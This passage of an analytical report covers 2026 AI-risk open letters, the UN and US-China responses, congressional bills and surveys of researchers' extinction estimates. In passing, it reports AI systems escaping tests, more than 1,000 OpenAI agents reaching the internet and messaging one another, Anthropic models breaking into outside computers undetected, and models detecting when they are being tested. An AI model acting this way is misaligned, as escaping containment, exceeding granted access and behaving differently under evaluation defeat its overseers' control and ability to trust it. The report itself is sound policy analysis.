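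Other critics suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors. O'Callahan replied that he knew some of the signatories and believed they were sincere. But he could speak only for the people he knew, and sincere people can still benefit from a rule. Limits on the most advanced models would bind the leading companies first, which counts against the suspicion, but they could also stop rivals from overtaking those companies. The letter contained no actual proposal, so nobody could check which effect would be larger.

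Money is another obstacle to slowing AI. Axios reported that about 40% of the stock market was tied to AI, so a government that slowed the industry could alarm many investors. This helps explain why a politician might prefer not to have the tools for a slowdown, though it does not make a slowdown unwise.

### The letter for open-weight models

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter led by Microsoft and dated 24 July, made a different argument about safety four days before the employees published theirs. The 235 companies and organisations that signed it included Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. An open-weight model is one that anybody can download, run and modify. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.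 They also argued that independent researchers can find weaknesses in open models. Willison read the letter as an attempt to stop the government from restricting open models on safety grounds.

It was published before the employees' letter, so it was not a counter-letter disputing their claims. The two requests are still in tension, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. An international agreement to slow down would be harder to enforce if anyone could keep improving the latest models at home, although automating AI research at the largest scale would still need data centres.

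OpenAI supported both letters, though it signed the first one late. Meta supported the open-weights letter, and its chief scientist signed the employees' letter as an individual. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. In a position published on 27 July, it warned that criminals and authoritarian governments could misuse powerful models, but denied that it had ever advocated a ban on open ones. The 235 company signatures reflect decisions by the companies' leaders and don't show what their engineers believe.

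### The chief executives go to the United Nations

The employees had asked only for the option to slow down, but Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) dates the essay to 12 September and reports that leaders of other AI companies joined the call.

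He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how an AI might deceive people or escape control. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

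Amodei's essay is the clearest link between the employees' letter and later events. He borrowed the phrase "pacing the frontier" and linked it to the letter's website. But he gave two other reasons for his change of mind: the speed-up in AI research since the summer and the break-in at Hugging Face. He had also signed the letter, so it can hardly have persuaded him. Jacob Coxon, a less prominent signatory from Anthropic, resigned that month over the same dangers.

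On 23 September Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting France had convened. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that, if managed poorly, AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". He asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, and to set common standards for testing models. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he asked for international standards, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models in the week or so since their leaders first called for pacing.

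Altman and Amodei had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, so their warnings were not new. Publicly asking governments for particular controls committed them to more than signing that sentence had, but they risked little by asking while the most powerful government at the meeting was refusing. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance. Trump had taken the same position at the General Assembly the day before.

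### Washington and Beijing

Two days after the Security Council met, the White House announced an agreement with China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI". *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a report on the summit, notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said the technology must develop under human control.

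The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

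Nobody seems to have linked the dialogue or the November talks to the employees' letter. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* comes closest, but it says only that the September agreement followed weeks of growing calls for regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Altman's request for channels to report incidents came only two days before the announcement, and Bessent had said before the summit that the two countries were already discussing a way to notify each other. The break-in at Hugging Face had also given both governments an obvious reason to want one.

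The agreement covers only part of what the employees requested. An incident channel lets one government warn another after something has gone wrong, but the signatories wanted tools for slowing AI research before anything went wrong. The dialogue might lead to such tools, but neither government had announced any by early December.

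## The September 2026 warnings by individual researchers and the reaction in Congress

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Two colleagues still at the company publicly agreed. Nobody collected signatures, but within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. The best-developed bills they promoted predated Coxon's post, and none seems to have become law by early December.

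### What the three researchers said

Coxon had spent three years building AI models, the last four months at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that this could happen before 2030. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. He gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that models were becoming harder to monitor while companies felt pressure to win. He said that models that could tell when someone was testing them had once been science fiction and were now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

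Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, research on making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising AI systems as they become more capable, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He said more senior employees were generally more concerned. He was speaking in a personal capacity, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

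Coxon said AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade but gave no probability, while Hubinger gave a 10% chance over ten years. If that risk were spread evenly, the chance by the end of the decade would be only about 3% or 4%. Hubinger could therefore agree that AI might kill everyone by then and still think it very unlikely.

All three men also described what other AI developers believe. They knew many such people, but a researcher who fears extinction probably talks most to colleagues who fear it too. The men gave no list of names or count of colleagues to support their claims, which resemble Dan Hendrycks's 2023 remark that many people in AI were privately worried. Campaigners soon made the evidence sound broader than it was. In *Congress*, a petition for a ban on superintelligence, Food & Water Watch wrote that "top AI scientists" put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%.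 The plural is defensible, because Geoffrey Hinton has given a figure of 10% to 20%, but it doesn't show how many scientists hold this view.

### 150 million views

Coxon had also signed the employees' letter in July, but attracted little notice as one of more than a thousand signatories. Six weeks later, his post received over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). One user can view a post several times, but few open letters are likely to have reached an audience of that size.

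The comparison is useful because Coxon held much the same fears when he signed the employees' request as when he resigned. But it doesn't isolate the effect of resigning, because the wording also differed. The employees asked for ways to control the speed of AI research and did not use the word "extinction", whereas Coxon wrote about everyone dying. A mild letter with 150 million views, or a blunt one that nobody shared, would help separate the effect of the wording from that of his resignation.

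People had given similar warnings before, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, but those warnings had often failed to spread. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, found the resignation unsurprising and the replies from Anthropic staff more shocking. That is only one reader's reaction, but it suggests that part of the alarm came from two employees who had not resigned.

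Some critics again suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products, this time to raise their valuations as well as to win favourable rules. Axios' reporters disagreed because they had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and had heard growing fear. They also admitted that the warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Hubinger's reply is hard to explain as hype, because an executive might like customers to hear that future models will be immensely powerful, but would hardly want them to hear that the company had no plan for controlling them.

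Forlini instead complained that Coxon had frightened the public without saying what anyone should do. The 2023 extinction statement had also left legislators without guidance on how to act.

### The first week in Congress

Congress was still away from Washington when Coxon resigned. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported on 10 September that the reaction was broader than it had been to earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and included lawmakers who do not often engage forcefully in debates about AI. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by 11 September dozens of members had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

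The members agreed more on the urgency than on what to do. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, promoted his AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, took a calmer tone that week, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking.

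Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, a temporary panel that Congress creates for one subject. Lieu had privately suggested the same idea to House Democratic leaders. Some members disliked it because the panel might intrude on the work of existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support and a decent chance of being created. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had not decided whether to pursue it if his party won the majority.

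The senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." In this lawmaker's experience, people who brought extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a select committee, because it could learn about AI and "do that work for me". Support for the committee is therefore poor evidence that a member believed the warnings.

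House Republican leaders did very little. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. He gave no sign of wanting broader AI rules. By 9 September, critics quoted by Common Dreams were already attacking Congress for inaction. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that members routinely voiced concern about AI but had failed to pass safeguards.

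The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was more active. He was working on a safety bill with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to sources quoted in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), it was the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027. Alex LaCasse, writing for a professional association for privacy specialists, took Gold's report to mean that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. This is doubtful, because less than two days after Coxon resigned, Gold described the bill as already in progress. His post may well have sped up the negotiations, but the senators had probably begun them earlier.

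### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. The department would then have to approve each advanced system before a company released it.

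The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. This limit is an improvement on the pause letter's "more powerful than GPT-4" because a company can count operations before it starts training. But like other limits on computation, it becomes less effective as engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations.

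The definition of superintelligence is less satisfactory, because the summary of 3 September includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only equalled people would count, though few researchers would call it superintelligent. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors would also ban certain capabilities regarded as warning signs, including the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

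Sanders and Casar did not present the ban as a response to expert consensus. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary, cites no experts or signed statements, although the bill would give the department an advisory board of experts. The press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on recent incidents and the companies' own promises. It describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that reached the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, including "We should obey collective". According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The office also accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking their promises to stop or delay work if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards.

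Sanders had already used open letters as evidence in March, when his office published the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws on AI. The bill opens with findings that explain why Congress should act. According to an official summary, *Section by Section* (2026), they quote the pause letter at length, with the figure of over 1,000 signatories from its first days, and also quote the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. They include Hinton's estimate of the risk but do not mention the extinction statement.

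The letters were therefore useful to a senator who was building a case. By September he had stories of AI systems breaking out of their tests, which are more vivid than a list of names and do not require readers to trust anyone's forecast. The difference between the two documents may exaggerate this change, since the one-page September summary has little room for quotations.

The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar also differs from the 2025 statement in that it is permanent, so only a new law could end it. The statement's signatories would have let the prohibition end once there was scientific consensus and public support.

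Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who had signed the July letter, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These employees committed themselves to far more than the July signatories had, because they supported a specific ban that would stop much of their employers' work.

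Others shared the sponsors' concern but opposed their bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek one, but the pause would start immediately. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, opposed any ban because it would delay medical and scientific advances and keep costs high for families. This is a real drawback, and how much it matters depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is.

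### After the November elections

The main proposals had reached different stages before Coxon resigned, and they face different obstacles in 2027.

| Proposal | Main supporters | Before 8 September | Needs the president? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Introduced in July | Yes |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | Announced on 3 September | Yes |
| Senate safety bill | Klobuchar, Cruz, Thune | Probably under negotiation | Yes |
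| Select committee on AI | Gallego, Lieu | No public proposal known | No |

None of these proposals seems to have taken effect by early December 2026. The ban had been introduced in both chambers by then, but in late November Food & Water Watch was still asking members of Congress to sponsor it. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

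Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. A House select committee needs only a House vote, so Democrats could create one without his approval. The committee could hold hearings and gather evidence but could not restrict companies.

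The quickest formal action came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Cappelletti counts him among several possible presidential candidates who hurried out AI proposals that month.

### Why this warning moved more lawmakers

The recent incidents best explain the bills. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a page on Lieu's website, dates his bill to within days of OpenAI's announcement that two of its models had escaped a test. Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about break-ins by its models, and again on 2 September to call its answers insufficient (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In another letter, his office asked Speaker Johnson for hearings and noted that Anthropic had failed to detect the break-ins for months. All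 of this happened before Coxon resigned.

But the incidents alone do not explain why dozens of other members waited until the second week of September, since most of the news was already weeks old. Coxon's post gave them an occasion to speak. The post probably would have mattered less without the incidents, though this can't be tested. A lawmaker who had just read about models breaking into other companies' computers could more easily believe that the models' makers were losing control. Hajdari (2026) described Coxon's exit as following a summer of containment failures.

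The approaching election also doesn't explain why the reactions were so different. It was 14 weeks away when the employees published their letter in July and eight weeks away when Coxon resigned, and that difference is too small to account for them. The election better explains what members did next. Many Democrats said they would deal with AI in 2027 if voters gave them a majority, and Joe Morelle of New York said Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing. Such a promise is easy to make before an election. If the same members spend time on AI in 2027, when the next election is far off, that will be evidence that they meant it.

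Coxon's personal sacrifice made his warning more credible, and he could not have hoped for a promotion by making it. However, others had made sacrifices before him with less effect. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he expected to lose his shares because he refused to promise not to criticise the company. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have given up less than a long-serving employee would. None of the lawmakers whom Solender quoted mentioned the shares.

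They and Sanders mentioned that the warnings came from inside the industry. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said that everyone wanted regulation, "including the industry". Sanders told reporters that if the companies' leaders admitted they were losing control, it was irresponsible to let them continue. Politicians choose reasons that will persuade voters, so these statements are imperfect evidence of what moved them. Insiders had also been warning about AI for years, and Sam Altman had said only days earlier that it was entering a frightening phase. What may have been new was that current employees openly admitted their company lacked a plan. But the resignation, the blunt wording and the colleagues' agreement all came within about a day, so we can't tell from this one case which mattered most.

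It is even harder to tell how far the earlier letters prepared lawmakers for Coxon's warning. Lieu had signed one, and Sanders had quoted two. On 15 September Sanders spoke at a Washington conference on AI that Steve Bannon, who had signed the 2025 statement, also attended. Some of the same people were therefore involved in both the letters and the September reaction, but they might have been just as active without any letter. The anonymous committee Democrat had heard extreme predictions before and had lost some trust in the people who made them. For at least one lawmaker, then, earlier warnings seem to have made Coxon's less convincing.

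## How signatures compare with surveys of AI researchers

The researchers who warned of extinction in September 2026 did not say how many of their colleagues agreed with them, but surveys can provide an estimate. Surveyors choose a group, such as everyone who has published at certain conferences, and write to all of its members or a random sample. They know how many people replied, and some replies come from people who would never sign a letter. Respondents can also give their own probabilities without endorsing a statement someone else wrote.

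Most AI researchers who answer surveys think that catastrophic risk deserves attention, but their estimates of the risk range from 0% to 100%. Surveys also have a serious weakness, because most of the researchers invited do not reply.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, reports the most recent expert probabilities, which a standing panel gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert answer was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

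A median of 10% means that at least half of the experts gave 10% or more for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't give the exact share or the number of experts who answered. In November 2025 the institute announced that the panel had 339 members from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. It selected them as leading experts, so they are not a random sample of AI researchers. The question also covered disasters that most people would survive, so an expert who answered consistently must put the probability of extinction no higher than their answer, and probably lower.

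Combining the two scenarios into one overall risk requires knowing how likely the experts consider each scenario. In 2025 the institute asked them to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of the world in 2030. On average they predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, then changed its wording after a critic objected. Experts with very different beliefs about the future could both answer 23%. One might be sure that 23% of the panel would call progress rapid, while another might see a 23% chance that everyone would.

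For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements and did not ask for a probability, so the survey has no median estimate of the risk and no figure for the share of respondents who put it above 10%. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

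The first two percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements, unless many people skipped one of the questions. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that the public debate exaggerates a danger that researchers should still take seriously. AI safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work. Even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, about 75% of the other respondents did too.

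Such surveys may count events far short of extinction as catastrophes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a June 2026 MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years. The researchers counted as catastrophic anything that caused over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the result is almost no evidence about extinction. The forecasting institute's experts similarly gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, but thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity much less likely.

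A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more researchers than any of these. Tech Brew (2025) reports that it questioned 4,260 people in the summer of 2024, and that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. This was the survey in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. The 3% suggests that few researchers think of extinction first, but it is not an estimate of how many think it possible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but regards disinformation as certain could name disinformation. The team did not ask for probabilities. According to Responsible AI UK, it valued the answers for showing how people close to the technology perceive its risks, rather than for their power to predict.

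### The AI Impacts survey and its wording

Probably the largest survey to ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction is now three years old. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts got responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues, about 15% of those it contacted. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but they do not seem to have appeared.

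AI Impacts asked people how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question. Even this version is not only about extinction, because it includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

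Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked about the same outcome as a result of human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%. The two results are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could kill everyone, and it can't be more likely than all of the ways combined. No individual was inconsistent, since each person saw only one version. Presumably, mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to imagine.

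The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance also depended on the question, ranging from 38% to 51%. The 38% comes from a question in which respondents supposed that AI could outperform humans at every task, then divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome. Someone can therefore make researchers sound more or less alarmed by choosing which figure to quote, without misreporting the survey.

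Members of the public are far more sensitive to wording. In 2023 the forecasting institute asked some of them for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median was 5%. Others were asked for it as 1 in some number, and their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The two groups also saw different example probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Researchers who work with probabilities every day should be harder to influence, but the results from AI Impacts suggest that wording affects them too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection and anchoring (staying close to a number one has just seen). It suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly can help separate real changes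 of mind from noise, though this would not correct for a panel that was unrepresentative from the start.

### Why 5% can sound high or low

A median estimate near 5% supports both the claim that researchers are widely concerned and the claim that fear of extinction is a minority view. A 5% chance that everyone dies amounts to 400 million expected deaths. That risk would be intolerable on most government scales, and at least half of the respondents put the chance at 5% or more.

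On the other hand, at least half also put it at 5% or less, and hardly anybody would normally say that she "expects" something to which she gives a chance of one in twenty. The mean limits how many respondents can have been deeply pessimistic. Suppose that a share *s* of them gave a probability of 50% or more, and everyone else gave zero. The mean would then be at least

*s* × 50%

which exceeds the actual mean of 16.2% if *s* is above 32%. At least two-thirds of the respondents therefore thought that AI would more likely than not leave humanity alive and in control. The true figure was probably higher, since many of the others gave more than zero. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

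*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 2023 extinction statement and the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance as evidence of "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes are a significant threat that should be addressed. But 62% gave less than 10%. The claim can still be right if a chance of a few per cent already counts as significant. That is a reasonable view, but it is a judgement about how much danger to accept, and a survey can't settle whether it is correct.

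### AI experts and superforecasters

AI researchers may know a lot about AI and still be poor at estimating probabilities. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts on various threats to humanity exchanged arguments with 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting mostly political events. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* puts the final median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% among the experts, based on only 29 AI specialists, and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

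The two groups were somewhat closer on the risk of a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The AI experts put the chance at 12% and the superforecasters at about 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI to look for the sources of their disagreement. Even after hearing each other's arguments, the worried participants gave a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%.

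The tournament's forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked yet, but some of its shorter-term forecasts can. In these, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the advances in AI that then occurred, and the experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a page partly summarised by a language model. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

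Accurate forecasts of AI progress are a reason to trust experts more on how fast AI will improve, but they are weaker evidence that the experts are right about extinction. People who generally overrate AI will look like good forecasters whenever progress is fast, and someone can correctly predict that AI will master mathematics without knowing how it will affect people. But the 2026 expert panel thought a catastrophe five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, so anyone whose low estimate of the risk relied on slow progress has reason to raise it.

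More recent forecasts also seem to have been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts and superforecasters predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. That length was 1.5 hours on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that the length of task that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% length has grown at the same rate since April, it will reach about 7.5 hours by the end of the year, roughly twice what either group predicted.

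The superforecasters are no longer consistently the more sceptical group. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected, and gave a higher chance than the experts of a major accident or attack involving AI by 2050. Users of the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

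| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through loss of control | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, after rapid progress | 10% |

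### Who replies, and what they know

If 85% of the people contacted never answer, the respondents may not be representative. One researcher told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that she had ignored her invitation from AI Impacts because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the replies over-represented junior people and those keen to be heard.

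The size of the error from non-response depends on how much more likely one group is to reply than another. Suppose that 40% of respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. If such researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 25% of everyone contacted. If they were half as likely to reply, because they were busy or tired of the subject, they would make up 57%. AI Impacts paid its respondents and said little in its invitations about the questions, so people had less opportunity to opt in or out because of their views on extinction. That makes a twofold difference in reply rates less likely but doesn't rule it out.

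Selection can be much stronger when people know the subject in advance. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean, and their median was between 40% and 60%. The audience also differed from the researchers in other ways and answered more than two years later. Still, people who attend an event about existential risk are plainly self-selected for interest in it, as are people who sign a letter about it.

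Even if every researcher responded, their answers might be unreliable, because building AI may not make someone an expert on its long-run effects. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, told Scientific American that he did not think most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". An engineer who trains language models knows how reliably they follow instructions today. To estimate the chance of extinction, she would also have to predict how governments, armies and rival companies will behave, and she may know no more about that than anyone else who reads the news.

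Field found that many AI researchers had not studied the arguments for the risk either. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his figures 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or very well.

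Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from ignorance of the research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also gave respondents short passages, some of them arguing for the danger, and found no clear change in their opinions. This result doesn't support his explanation, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

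Safety researchers know the arguments about extinction risk best, but many of them chose the field because they found those arguments convincing, so surveying only them would replace one bias with another. It is probably most sensible to treat researchers' estimates as evidence that informed people can't rule extinction out, and to put little weight on whether the median is 3% or 10%.

Asking AI models does not avoid these problems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human researchers gave. But developers train their models on much of the same writing, including reports of earlier surveys and statements, so the models' answers are far from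 independent.

### Counting climate researchers by their signatures

*Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) is the one serious attempt to measure scientific agreement from signatures. It classed 1,372 climate researchers by whether they were convinced that human activity had caused most of the recent warming. The 903 classed as convinced had contributed to the scientific volume of the United Nations climate panel's 2007 report or signed a statement supporting its findings. The 472 classed as unconvinced had signed a statement disputing those findings. Three people were in both groups.

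Among the 50, 100 and 200 researchers who had published the most papers on climate, 97% to 98% were convinced.

The unconvinced were 34% of the full list, but about 10% of those with at least 20 climate papers and only 2.5% of the top 200. The 34% mostly reflects how hard the organisers of sceptical statements had worked to collect names. By looking at publications, Anderegg and his colleagues avoided the main fault of the Oregon Petition, whose signatories needed no expertise on the climate.

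Critics replied that people who sign statements are not a random sample of scientists. The study left out researchers who had doubts but never signed anything, and those who agreed with the panel but had not contributed to its report. Contributing to the report also didn't necessarily mean endorsing its conclusions, since someone might have supplied only a few paragraphs about ocean currents. And if journals were biased against sceptics, as some sceptics alleged, counting papers would understate the sceptics' expertise.

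These are good objections to the method, but the answer was probably right, because a survey gave almost the same one. *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Doran and Zimmerman, 2009) reported a survey to which 10,257 earth scientists were invited and 3,146 responded. Of the 77 specialists who mostly published on climate change and answered the question about its cause, 75 (97%) said that human activity was a significant factor. The group was small and about 70% of those invited did not reply, but a survey has different biases from a list of signatures, so their agreement is reassuring.

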